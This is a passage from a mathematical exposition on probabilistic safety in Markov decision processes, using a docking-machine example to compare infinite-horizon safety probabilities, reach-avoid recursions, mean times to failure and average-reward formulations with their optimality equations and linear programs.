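Suppose that the dock is slightly faulty, and a docked machine moves to x with probability one in a million at each step. The model has barely changed, but no state is now safe with certainty. K_1 is empty, and the probability of staying safe forever falls from 5/6 to 0. Over finite horizons the change is much smaller:

| Steps | Docked, with leak | From w, no leak | From w, with leak |
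|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 100,000 | 0.905 | 0.833 | 0.754 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.368 | 0.833 | 0.307 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.833 | 0.00004 |

A small enough leak barely changes the probability of surviving a fixed number of steps. But with any fixed leak, however small, that probability approaches 0 as the number of steps grows. The infinite-horizon value is this limit, so it is 0 for every positive leak and jumps when the leak reaches 0.

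The same thing happens to error bounds. Suppose a model's probability for each set of next states is off by at most ε. Each step of the recursion then adds at most ε to the error, so the safety probability over N steps is off by at most Nε. For the leak, ε is one in a million, so the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.001, which is almost exactly the true difference for a docked machine. After a million steps the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

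No argument from the one-step error alone can guarantee a small error in the probability of staying in C for ever. Tkachev and Abate take any process with a positive safety probability from some starting state and add a small chance, at each step, of a jump to a state drawn from a fixed distribution that sometimes lands outside C. The one-step error can be made as small as one likes, but the altered process almost surely leaves C, so its safety probability is 0. Since the original safety probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 from some starting states, the largest error over all states is 1.

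Other small errors have little effect. If the cautious action in fact docks the machine with probability 0.49 and fails with probability 0.11, the safety probability falls only from 0.833 to 0.817. In a finite model, V_∞ changes continuously unless an error makes an impossible transition possible, or the reverse, in which case it can jump.

This is a serious problem for models estimated from data. An engineer would have to watch docked machines for about three million steps without a leak to rule out a rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, and a rate of one in ten million would still be plausible. Tkachev and Abate point out that a negligible change to a model fitted only to measurements can remove all its absorbing subsets. With approximate transition probabilities, their version of the deletion procedure can prove that no absorbing subset exists, but not that one does. Evidence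 for K_1 has to come from known features of the system, such as a mechanical latch or a physical limit on the disturbances. Wu and colleagues, for example, use samples to estimate the properties they need of the disturbance distribution, but they assume that the dynamics and the range of the disturbances are known.

### Noise without bounds

Many control models use Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. If C is bounded and the noise strength stays above some minimum, the system has at least a fixed probability p > 0 of leaving C at each step, from any state. The survival probability over N steps is then at most (1 − p)^N, which tends to 0 as N grows, so the safety probability is 0 under every policy. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives this as the reason for working with the probability of leaving within a fixed number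 of steps. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does the same, but mentions exceptions, such as systems in which the noise can have only a bounded effect.

A value of 0 is a poor measure of how dangerous such a system is. Suppose a controller can return a temperature to the middle of its allowed band at every step, after which Gaussian noise moves it. The probability of staying safe forever is 0 whether the band extends three or six standard deviations to each side. With three, the risk per step is 0.0027, and the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 7 per cent. With six, the risk per step is about two in a billion, and the chance of staying safe for a million steps is 99.8 per cent.

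That zero need not worry a designer if it comes only from the Gaussian tail, which is often just a convenient approximation, since real disturbances usually have physical limits. In that case, the infinite-horizon value depends entirely on the part of the model that is least likely to be accurate. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses a finite horizon to avoid this problem with unbounded noise, and also because, it argues, infinite-horizon guarantees for bounded noise do not capture different levels of risk. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) also uses a finite horizon for Gaussian noise.

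### Finite horizons, mean times and decay rates

A finite horizon is the natural choice for a task of known length, such as a flight or a ten-hour shift. For a system that runs until it fails, any horizon is somewhat arbitrary, and the mean time to failure, E[τ_O], may be more useful. It equals the sum of the survival probabilities P(τ_O > t) over all t ≥ 0. A controller can therefore maximise it as an ordinary total reward, where each step before the first violation earns a reward of 1.

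Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, study processes that reach an absorbing set in finite expected time under every policy. They use the occupation measure, which gives the expected number of steps the process spends in each state with each action before absorption. They show that every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupation measure. Since the measure's total is the mean time to absorption, history-dependent policies cannot achieve a longer mean time to failure than stationary ones. The leaky machine with permanent violations meets their condition, but the original machine does not, because a docked machine never fails. Its mean time to failure from w is infinite whether it is cautious or fast, so the mean cannot distinguish a 5/6 probability of staying safe from a probability of 0.8.

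The decay rate is a third option. It is the fraction of surviving runs that fail per step in the long run. In a finite model with a fixed stationary policy, it is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to the states in C that the run can reach. For the leaky machine, starting in w and always taking the same action there, the measures are:

| Action in w | Survives 1,000 steps | Mean time to failure (steps) | Decay rate per step |
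|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 0.833 | 833,335 | 0.000001 |
| fast | 0.799 | 800,001 | 0.000001 |
| loiter | below 10⁻²² | 20 | 0.05 |

The decay rate does not depend on early losses, so it is the same for cautious and fast machines. The mean time to failure includes early losses, but a few very long runs can outweigh them. One in six cautious machines fails before docking, usually within a few steps. A machine with a constant risk of one in 500,000 per step has a much shorter mean time to failure than the cautious machine, but it is the better choice for a 1,000-step task because it survives with probability 0.998, compared with 0.833.

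For a system with a nearly safe region, it therefore makes sense to report both the probability of reaching the region before a violation and the rate of failure once there. For the cautious machine, these are 5/6 and one in a million per step. Its probability of surviving N steps is very nearly (5/6) × (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N once N exceeds about ten. If later measurements show that the leak is ten times larger, only the second number changes noticeably.

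## Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states

Many tasks require reaching a goal as well as staying safe. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, give the examples of an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision and an investor who wants to reach a level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. The relevant quantity is the reach-avoid probability P(τ_R < τ_O), the chance that the system enters the reach set R before the avoid set O. For the machine, this is the chance of docking before a violation. The reach-avoid probability is also a value function, and its recursion differs from the one for staying safe mainly in its starting values.

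### Reaching the goal by a deadline

Suppose the system has N steps to reach R. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, write the probability of success as the expectation of a sum of products, a form they call sum-multiplicative:

P(τ_R < τ_O, τ_R ≤ N) = E[ Σ_{j=0}^{N} ( Π_{i<j} 1_{C∖R}(s_i) ) × 1_R(s_j) ].

The term for step j is 1 if the state at step j is in R and every earlier state is in C but outside R. For the run w, w, d, d, the terms are 0, 0, 1, 0. The last term is 0 because the machine already docked at step 2. If the products used C instead of C∖R, the sum would count this run twice.

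Let H_n(s) be the best achievable probability of success from s with n steps left. With no steps left, H_0 = 1_R. With n + 1 steps left, the term for the present step is 1_R(s). All later terms share the factor 1_{C∖R}(s), and once that factor is outside the expectation, what remains is the same kind of sum for the next state with n steps left. Hence

H_{n+1}(s) = 1_R(s) + 1_{C∖R}(s) × max_a Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) H_n(s′).

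The value is 1 on R and 0 on O. Everywhere else, it is the highest expected value of the next state over all available actions. Maximising one step at a time is valid for the same reason as in the recursion for staying safe.

For a machine in w the recursion is

H_{n+1}(w) = max{ 0.4 H_n(w) + 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 H_n(w) }.

The right-hand side is the same as for staying safe, but H_0(w) is 0, whereas V_0(w) was 1.

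| Steps left | Best chance of docking | First action | Best chance of staying safe | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | fast | 0.950 | loiter |
| 2 | 0.820 | cautious | 0.9025 | loiter |
| 3 | 0.828 | cautious | 0.861 | cautious |
| 4 | 0.831 | cautious | 0.844 | cautious |
| 5 | 0.832 | cautious | 0.838 | cautious |

With one step left, the best action is to go fast if the machine has to dock, and to loiter if it only has to stay safe. As the number of steps increases, the probability of docking rises and the probability of staying safe falls, with both columns approaching 5/6. The docking column also contains the lower bounds obtained earlier by fixing V(d) at 1 and starting from V(w) = 0.

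Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, extend the recursion to a system with an adversary, such as another aircraft whose intentions are unknown. At each step the controller acts and the adversary responds after seeing the action, so the maximum over actions becomes a maximum over the controller's actions of the minimum over the adversary's responses. Giving the adversary this advantage makes the result conservative, but it also means the controller never needs to randomise, which it might need to do if both chose at the same time.

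### Being at the goal at the end

Summers and Lygeros also treat a version in which the system must be in R at the final step N, having stayed in C until then. Here a single product is enough:

E[ 1_C(s_0) × … × 1_C(s_{N−1}) × 1_R(s_N) ].

The recursion is the same as the one for staying safe, except that it starts from 1_R instead of 1_C. *SReachTools Kernel Module* (2020), which describes software for such problems, calls the two versions the first-hitting and terminal-hitting time problems. Its definitions allow the sets to change from step to step, as they would for a drone landing on a moving ship.

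The versions agree for the machine because a docked machine stays docked. Suppose instead that the latch is loose and a docked machine slips back to w with probability 0.1 at each step. The best chance of docking at some point within one, two or three steps is still 0.8, 0.82 and 0.828, since the calculation never uses the transitions out of R. The best chance of being docked at the end is 0.8, 0.77 and 0.753. This second probability tends to 0 as the horizon grows, because every return to w exposes the machine to a further risk of at least 0.05. Reaching the goal at some point may be enough for a delivery robot, but a parked car must still be there at the end.

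Setting R = C in the final-step version recovers the product for staying safe. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) makes the same observation for continuous-time systems. In the deadline version, setting R = C would be useless because every run that starts in C would succeed at step 0.

*On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) uses the deadline version to compare rules for managing a depleted fishery. The stock must recover to between 150 and 400 units within five time steps with probability at least 0.9. With no fishing, starting stocks of about 45 units or more meet this standard. If the target catch shrinks in proportion to the stock whenever it is below 200, the threshold is about 65. With a constant target catch, no depleted stock meets the standard. These figures cover only the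 first recovery, and the stock could fall again afterwards.

### Without a deadline

H_n(s) never falls as n grows and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit H(s). Chatterjee and colleagues study this limit for general state spaces. They treat the problem as one of total reward, with a reward of 1 on entering R, and the run stops as soon as it enters R or O. (In their notation, O is the target.) They prove that H is the highest achievable reach-avoid probability, that it satisfies

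H(s) = 1_R(s) + 1_{C∖R}(s) × max_a Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) H(s′),

and that a deterministic stationary policy achieves it. Their conditions include compact sets of actions and transition probabilities that vary continuously with state and action. They also assume that every run enters R or O in finite time, whichever Markov policy the controller follows.

The machine satisfies this last assumption, since every action in w has at least a 5 per cent chance of moving it out of w. An example in their paper also satisfies it. In that example, a number must enter the interval from −1 to 1 before it leaves the interval from −3 to 3. At each step the controller can shift the number by up to 1 in either direction, and standard normal noise then shifts it again. The noise is unbounded, so no run can stay undecided forever. With one step left, the best action is to move as far towards 0 as the controls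 allow, which from 2 gives a 48 per cent chance of success. With two steps left, the best first action already has no closed-form formula.

Under this assumption, the equation for H has only one solution that takes values between 0 and 1 and is 0 on O. A run that does not reach R first must reach O first, so maximising the chance of success is the same as minimising the chance of a violation. Chatterjee and colleagues note that if the controller receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of γ for a violation, the best policy is the same for every γ ≥ 0.

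The assumption is natural for systems with unbounded noise. It fails for a system that can wait safely.

### A machine that can wait

Suppose the machine has a fourth action, hold, which keeps it in w with certainty. The highest probability of staying safe forever from w then rises from 5/6 to 1, and K_1 grows from {d} to {w, d}. The machine can achieve this probability by always holding, but then it never docks.

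A run now has three possible outcomes. It can enter R first, enter O first, or stay in C∖R forever, and the three probabilities add up to 1:

| Action always taken in w | Docks first | Violates first | Neither | Safe forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 |
| fast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| loiter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A docked machine is always safe, so the probability of staying safe is the sum of the "docks first" and "neither" columns. Holding is the safest policy, but it is no more likely to dock than loitering, which is certain to end in a violation.

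The best policy now depends on the size of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for docking and a penalty γ for a violation, the cautious machine earns 5/6 − γ/6 on average and the holding machine earns 0. If γ is above 5, the best policy is to hold forever. A designer who wants the machine to dock as often as possible within a fixed limit on violations therefore needs a separate constraint, which the later section on performance under a required safety probability covers.

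Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy, even without the hold action. This doesn't happen in an ordinary discounted problem, but here the length of a run depends on the policy. In the original machine, the reward is 1 for docking, −1 for a violation and 0 for each step in w. The best policy is to be cautious, with an expected total of 2/3. Adding 1 to every reward raises the cautious policy's expected total to 3.3, but it raises the loitering policy's to 20, because the loitering machine spends an average of 20 steps in w before its inevitable violation.

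### The smallest solution

With the hold action, the equation for a machine in w becomes

H(w) = max{ 0.4 H(w) + 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 H(w), H(w) }.

Every number from 5/6 to 1 solves the equation. Holding leaves the value unchanged, so any value that the other actions do not exceed is a solution. The true reach-avoid probability is the smallest of these, 5/6.

In general, the reach-avoid probability H is the least non-negative fixed point of the recursion. To see this, let U be any non-negative solution. Applying the recursion to the zero function gives H_0 = 1_R, and applying it to U gives U. Since 0 ≤ U and the recursion preserves order, H_0 ≤ U. Repeating the step gives H_n ≤ U for every n, so H ≤ U. Ramponi and colleagues prove this for processes without control. They also give an extreme example in which R is empty and every state is allowed. The chance of reaching R is then 0, but every constant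 function solves the equation. The probability of staying safe, by contrast, is the greatest fixed point that does not exceed 1.

Tkachev and Abate explain the extra solutions for the case without control. The difference between any two solutions of the reach-avoid equation solves the equation for staying in C∖R. Under the compactness and continuity conditions given earlier, extra solutions therefore exist exactly when C∖R contains an absorbing subset, where a run can remain undecided forever. Without such a subset, the error from stopping after n steps shrinks geometrically. For the always-cautious machine, their bound on the error is 0.4ⁿ/0.6, which after five steps is 0.017, about twice the true error.

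A starting guess that is too low can make the computed probability of staying safe too low, whereas for reaching a goal, a guess that is too high can make the result too high. If a program starts with H(w) = 0.9, it computes 0.86 for being cautious and 0.9 for holding, so it returns 0.9 and selects holding, even though that policy docks the machine with probability 0. Starting from any guess between 0 and the true value avoids this error, because the recursion then converges to the true value from below.

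Knowing the true value is still not enough to choose an action. At w, where H(w) = 5/6, being cautious and holding both attain the maximum. In the problem of staying safe, a policy that always takes a maximising action is optimal, but here it may never reach the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues explain the difference with two terms from the theory of gambling. A policy is thrifty if its actions never reduce the best achievable probability of success, and equalizing if the expected value of the runs still undecided tends to 0. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both. Holding forever is thrifty but not equalizing, because the machine never docks and its value stays at 5/6. In a finite model, a controller can avoid this problem by choosing among the maximising actions so that R remains reachable from every state with a positive value.

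Starting from 0 avoids the spurious solutions but doesn't determine when to stop. In an example in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), a program with a tolerance of 0.05 stops after four rounds, when its answer is still 0.08 too low. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a remedy, which is to run a second iteration downwards from 1 so that the true value always lies between the two. With the hold action, however, the upper iteration stays at 1 for a machine in w and the gap never closes.

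The obstacle is an end component, a group of states in which the controller can keep the system forever while still being able to move from any state in the group to any other. In the machine, the state w and the action hold form an end component. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes how to remove end components without changing the reach-avoid probabilities. The method assigns the value 0 to groups with no way out and merges each of the others into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. In the machine, this deletes hold, and the upper and lower iterations then both approach 5/6, the same value as in the original model. Finding end components is fast because it depends only on which transitions are possible. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a graph algorithm that finds them in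 less than quadratic time.

Linear programming also avoids the problem. Schmid and Lygeros give a linear program for the version with a deadline. It finds the smallest function that is at least as large as the expected next value under every action. In a finite model, the same idea works without a deadline. For the machine, the program minimises H(w) subject to H(w) ≥ 0.4 H(w) + 0.5, H(w) ≥ 0.8 and H(w) ≥ 0.95 H(w). Holding adds only the condition H(w) ≥ H(w), which is always true, so the minimum is still 5/6.

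### Absorbing sets and complements

If the modeller makes the right sets absorbing, the last state alone shows whether a run succeeded. Which sets these are depends on the problem:

| Requirement over N steps | Make absorbing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in C | O | P(s_N ∈ C) |
| Enter R before O | R and O | P(s_N ∈ R) |
| Stay in C and be in R at step N | O | P(s_N ∈ R) |
| Enter O at some step | O | P(s_N ∈ O) |

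Making R absorbing in the third row would make that row the same as the second, because a machine that had slipped out of its dock would still count as docked. When both sets are absorbing, the reach-avoid probability without a deadline is also a long-run average reward, as the next section explains.

The first and last rows are complements, as in the earlier recursion for the probability of a violation. Schmid and Lygeros add that the highest probability of entering a set is 1 minus the lowest probability of staying outside it. For the original machine over ten steps, the highest probability of a violation is therefore 1 − 0.504 = 0.496.

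A run can fail to reach R before O without a violation, because it may never reach either. For the machine with the hold action, the lowest achievable probability of failing to dock is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, but the lowest achievable probability of a violation is 0.

Tkachev and colleagues use complements to handle more complicated tasks in the same framework. In their model of a power network, two towns have their own wind farms and energy stores and share a nuclear plant. One task is to raise the energy level of one town and then that of the other, while keeping the first town's level high and both within safe limits. They add the task's current stage to the state, so that completing the task means reaching a final stage and the recursion for reaching a set applies. The system never finishes the task of staying within safe limits forever, so they minimise the probability of leaving those limits,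 which happens at a definite moment, and subtract it from 1.

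## The safety probability as a long-run average reward

For the run w, x, w, d, the average of the indicators is 0.75 and their product is 0, so an average of indicators is not in general a safety probability. If the model makes every violation permanent, the safety probability equals the expected long-run average of the indicators, which is the gain of an ordinary average-reward problem. The theory of such problems then applies directly, including its linear programs and its treatment of constraints.

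### From the product to the average

Suppose every state in O is absorbing. For the machine, this is the version in which x is permanent. The reward is 1 for each step in C and 0 for each step in O. Fix a starting state s and any policy, including one that randomises or uses the whole history.

The expected reward at step k is P(s_k ∈ C), because the expected value of an indicator is a probability. No run returns from O to C, so a run that is in C at step k was also in C at every earlier step:

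P(s_k ∈ C) = P(τ_O > k).

The right-hand side never rises as k grows, and its limit is P(τ_O = ∞), the probability that the run never enters O. When a sequence of numbers converges, the average of its first N terms converges to the same limit, because any fixed number of early terms carries less and less weight. Therefore

g(s) = lim (1/N) [ P(τ_O > 0) + … + P(τ_O > N − 1) ] = P(τ_O = ∞) as N → ∞.

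For a machine that starts in w and is always cautious, both quantities approach 5/6:

| N | Probability of staying safe for N steps | Average reward over the first N steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| 1,000 | 0.833 | 0.834 |

The average converges much more slowly than the probability. Its error is about 0.28/N, while the error of the probability shrinks by a factor of 0.4 with every step. Simulating a system and averaging its rewards would therefore be a poor way to estimate the safety probability, but the identity is useful because it allows other methods to be used.

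The two objectives coincide only in the limit. Over a finite horizon they can favour different actions. To maximise the probability of staying safe, the machine should loiter when it has one or two steps left and be cautious when it has more. To maximise the expected number of safe steps, it should loiter with up to four steps left. A violation at the last step loses only one step of reward under the second objective, but under the first it makes the whole run count as a failure.

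In *On reachability of Markov chains*, Ávila and Junca (2019) proved the identity for the probability of reaching a set. They allow countably many states and require only that the process cannot leave the set under the policy in question. With a reward of 1 in the set, the gain is the probability of ever entering it. If the set is O, this is the probability of a violation, and subtracting it from 1 gives the safety probability. They point out that the identity reduces an event that depends on the whole run to probabilities that each concern a single time.

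In their 2025 paper, Omidi and colleagues applied the idea to staying safe, with only the unsafe states absorbing. The 2026 paper by Omidi and colleagues has a shorter proof, essentially the one above, which covers reaching a goal as well and holds for every policy. Combined with a standard theorem on average rewards, it also describes the safe sets. In a finite model, one deterministic stationary policy achieves the highest gain g*(s) from every starting state at once, so for every δ above 0 and up to 1,

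K_δ = { s : g*(s) ≥ δ }.

The 2025 paper states this result with a strict inequality, g*(s) > δ, but its definition of the safe set and its proof both use "at least". The strict version cannot be right, because no gain exceeds 1 and K_1 would always be empty. The docked machine is safe with certainty and has a gain of 1, so it belongs in K_1.

### Paying for the goal instead

The reach-avoid probability is the gain when R and O are both absorbing and each step in R has reward 1. The probability of being in R at step k is then the probability of having entered R by step k. As k grows, this rises to the probability of ever entering R, and the average reward rises to the same limit. A run that has entered O can no longer reach R, so the gain is P(τ_R < τ_O).

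Ávila and Junca prove that making the sets absorbing does not change this probability, because the first entry into either set determines the outcome. Both sets need to be absorbing for the gain to equal this probability. If x is repairable and only the dock is permanent, a cautious machine eventually docks with probability 1, so its gain is 1, but its probability of docking before a violation is still 5/6. If x is permanent and the machine has the loose latch from the previous section, it eventually ends up in x, so its gain is 0, although the probability is still 5/6.

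Making R absorbing assumes that the machine never leaves its dock, which is false in the loose-latch example. Under this assumption, the reward for staying in C has a gain of 5/6 from w, but the real machine can slip out of its dock, and its probability of staying safe forever is 0. One model can be used for both gains, as in the 2026 paper, only if the system stays safe once it reaches the goal or if violations after that point do not matter. For safety alone, a modeller should make only O absorbing.

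When both sets are absorbing, the difference between the two gains is the probability that the run stays in C∖R forever.

### When violations are not permanent

In the version with repairs, the reward still pays 1 for each step in C, but the average now means something else:

| Action always taken in w | Long-run share of safe steps, with repairs | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 1 | 0.833 |
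| fast | 1 | 0.8 |
| loiter | 0.909 | 0 |

A cautious machine may pass through x several times, but it eventually docks, and a finite number of unsafe steps does not affect the long-run average. A loitering machine never docks, and moves from w to x with probability 0.05 and back with probability 0.5, so it spends 0.5/0.55 = 10/11 of its time in w. Reading the average as a safety probability would give about 91 per cent for this machine, even though it is certain to have a violation.

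This error never makes the system look less safe than it is. Every run that never enters O contributes an average of 1, and no run contributes less than 0, so the long-run share of safe steps is never below the safety probability. The share also doesn't distinguish between policies that differ in safety. Any policy that eventually docks the machine has a share of 1, whether it gets there cautiously or fast.

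The long-run share of safe steps can still be the right measure. The owner of the building that occasionally gets too warm probably cares about the share of time it stays within the comfort range. If the owner wants the probability of never leaving that range, the modeller has to either make the first violation permanent or add a violation flag and give the reward only while the flag is unset.

### The average along a single run

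The gain is a limit of expected averages. One can instead take the long-run average of each run first and then the expectation. Either order can use the upper or the lower limit, which gives four conventions. Wang and Atia (2026) distinguish these in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* and note that they can disagree for some history-dependent policies. For a finite Markov chain, the upper and lower limits agree on almost every run, so the choice between them makes no difference (*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, 2025).

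When O is absorbing, all four conventions agree under any policy. A run that stays safe forever has an average of 1. A run that first enters O at step τ has collected τ units of reward after N > τ steps, so its average is τ/N, which tends to 0. Each run therefore has a limiting average of 1 or 0, and the expected limit is the probability of a safe run. This is a second proof of the identity. It also shows that five in six cautious machines have a limiting average of 1 and the rest have 0, so no individual machine has an average of 5/6.

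*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2014) uses a file-hosting service to explain why the distinction matters in general. A user has a 20 per cent chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and otherwise gets 20 kB per second. The expected speed, 416 kB per second, is a sensible measure for the operator, but a user who wants at least 1,500 kB per second cares about the 20 per cent chance of getting it. The paper calls the first measure the expectation objective and the second the satisfaction objective.

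In a model with a permanent O, the expected average and the probability that a run's average reaches a threshold both equal the safety probability, for every threshold above 0 and up to 1. The two fleets from the opening section, left to run forever, show how these two objectives can differ. The expected share of safe steps is 0.99 in both fleets. In the fleet where 1 per cent of the vehicles are always faulty, the other 99 per cent have an average of 1. In the fleet with independent risks, almost every vehicle has an average of 0.99 and none is safe forever.

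Without an absorbing set, even the long-run average of a single run can miss a violation. With repairs, almost every run of the cautious machine has an average of 1, including the runs that went through x. The probability of visiting x infinitely often can miss a violation too. It is 0 for the cautious machine, even though some of its runs go through x, and 1 for the loitering one. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2024) study a criterion of this kind in *Maximizing the Probability of Visiting a Set Infinitely Often* and stress that it does not depend on what happens over any finite horizon. A single violation is over after finitely many steps, so a criterion that depends only on the distant future will miss it unless the model makes it permanent.

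### Two equations

In the machine, the highest gain is 1 from d, 5/6 from w and 0 from x. A decision process is called multichain if, under some policy, the system can end up in one of several separate groups of states, so that the gain depends on the starting state. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, trace this structure to decisions the controller cannot undo. Their examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that damages its own parts on a risky route.

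Safety problems are of this kind almost by construction. The absorbing set O has a gain of 0, so if the highest gain is the same from every state, it is 0 everywhere and no state has any chance of staying safe forever. Methods that assume a constant gain, as many learning algorithms do, therefore cannot compute a nonzero infinite-horizon safety probability.

When the gain varies, it takes two equations to determine it. One way to find them, which Wang and Atia also use, starts from a long but finite horizon. Let U_n(s) be the highest expected total reward over n steps. It satisfies

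U_{n+1}(s) = max_a { 1_C(s) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) U_n(s′) }.

For large n, the total should be roughly n times the gain plus a correction for the early phase, U_n(s) ≈ n g(s) + h(s). Substituting this gives

(n + 1) g(s) + h(s) ≈ max_a { n Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) + 1_C(s) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }.

If two actions lead to different expected gains, the term with n eventually outweighs everything else. The controller must therefore maximise the expected gain first and use the remaining terms only to choose among the actions that tie. Matching the terms gives the multichain optimality equations, which Yu and Heidt write state by state:

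g(s) = max_{a ∈ A(s)} Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) = max_{a ∈ A_g(s)} { 1_C(s) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) },

where A_g(s) contains the actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. In a finite model these equations always have a solution. Its g is unique and equals the highest gain, while h is not unique. Adding the same constant to every h(s), for example, gives another solution.

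Inside C, the first equation is the infinite-horizon safety recursion, and it has the same weakness. It contains no reward, and as Wang and Atia note, every constant function satisfies it, so it does not determine g(d) or g(x).

The second equation supplies the missing scale. At d it reads g(d) + h(d) = 1 + h(d), so g(d) = 1. At x it reads g(x) + h(x) = 0 + h(x), so g(x) = 0. With these two values, the first equation at w becomes

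g(w) = max{ 0.4 g(w) + 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 g(w) },

and its only solution is 5/6, which being cautious attains. With h(d) and h(x) set to 0, the second equation at w is 5/6 + h(w) = 1 + 0.4 h(w), so h(w) = 5/18, about 0.28. This is the bias of the cautious policy, the expected total difference between the rewards received and the gain. It is also the 0.28 in the error of the average reward. Over a long horizon, a cautious machine expects to be safe for 5/18 of a step more than 5/6 of the time.

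### Choosing the right solution

The hold action, which keeps the machine in w with certainty, made the earlier recursions ambiguous. With g(d) = 1 and g(x) = 0, every value of g(w) from 5/6 upwards satisfies the first equation. The correct value is 1 for staying safe and 5/6 for docking. Previously the modeller had to know whether to look for the greatest or smallest solution, but here the reward determines which value applies.

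The first case is staying safe, where the reward in w is 1. Holding attains the maximum in the first equation for every candidate value, so the second equation requires g(w) + h(w) ≥ 1 + h(w), which gives g(w) ≥ 1. For candidate values above 5/6, holding is the only action that attains the maximum, so the inequality becomes an equality and g(w) = 1.

For docking, the reward in w is 0. If g(w) were above 5/6, holding would again be the only candidate, and the second equation would read g(w) + h(w) = h(w). This would give g(w) = 0, a contradiction, so g(w) = 5/6. Being cautious and holding then tie in the first equation. The second equation selects being cautious, because holding gives only h(w) on the right-hand side, while the left-hand side is 5/6 + h(w). The equations therefore also exclude the policy of holding forever, which preserves the best chance of docking but never uses it.

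This requires restricting the second maximum to the actions in A_g(s). If the maximum is over all actions, a solution may not give the highest gain. Ávila and Junca print the second equation this way and incorrectly state that any solution does. For docking with the hold action, take g(w) = 1, g(d) = 1, g(x) = 0, h(w) = −1 and h(d) = h(x) = 0. Holding attains the first maximum, since it leaves g(w) at 1. Going fast attains the unrestricted second maximum, since both sides are then 0. Both printed equations therefore hold with g(w) = 1, although the machine cannot dock with a probability above 5/6. No single action attains both maxima, so no policy corresponds to this solution. Wang and Atia give examples of the same failure in models where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within limits. The error does not affect Ávila and Junca's computations, which use a linear program.

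The bias can also distinguish between policies that have the same gain. In the machine with repairs, being cautious and going fast both have a gain of 1 from w, but their biases are −0.4 and −0.5. Each bias is the negative of the expected number of unsafe steps before the machine docks for good. If violations are permanent and the dock leaks, the gain is 0 everywhere, and the bias of the always-cautious policy from w is its mean time to failure, 833,335 steps.

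### The linear program

For a finite model, a linear program finds the highest gain from every state at once:

minimise Σ_s g(s)

subject to, for every state s and action a,

g(s) ≥ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) ≥ 1_C(s) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

Omidi and co-authors use this program in both of their papers. Ávila and Junca also use it, but replace 1_C with the indicator of the set to be reached.

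Any g that satisfies the constraints is an upper bound on the gain of every policy. To see this, follow a run from s under any policy. By the second constraint, the expected reward at step k is at most the expected value of g(s_k) + h(s_k) − h(s_{k+1}). By the first constraint, the expected value of g(s_k) never exceeds g(s). Adding up N steps, the h terms cancel except for the first and the last, so the average reward is at most

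g(s) + (1/N) ( h(s) − E[h(s_N)] ).

The second term vanishes as N grows, because h takes only finitely many values. So g(s) is at least the gain of any policy. The highest gain also satisfies the constraints for a suitable h, so it is the minimum. Any positive weights in the objective give the same answer. If the weight on w were 0, however, the program could return a g(w) above 5/6, because the objective would no longer include g(w).

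In the machine example, the constraints at d and x give g(d) ≥ 1 and g(x) ≥ 0. The first constraint at w then gives g(w) ≥ 5/6. All three bounds hold with equality at the minimum.

The program's h is not necessarily the bias. The second constraint applies to every action, including those that the second optimality equation leaves out. With h(d) = h(x) = 0, it gives the following conditions at w:

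| Action | Second constraint at w | Lowest h(w) |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 5/6 + h(w) ≥ 1 + 0.4 h(w) | 5/18 |
| fast | 5/6 + h(w) ≥ 1 | 1/6 |
| loiter | 5/6 + h(w) ≥ 1 + 0.95 h(w) | 10/3 |

So h(w) must be at least 10/3, twelve times the bias. Loitering sets this bound because h must cover the reward it collects over the long time before its violation. If h(w) is exactly 10/3, the second constraint is tight for loitering, the only action in w that is certain to end in a violation. An engineer who chose actions by looking for tight constraints could therefore choose the worst possible policy even with a correct table of safety probabilities.

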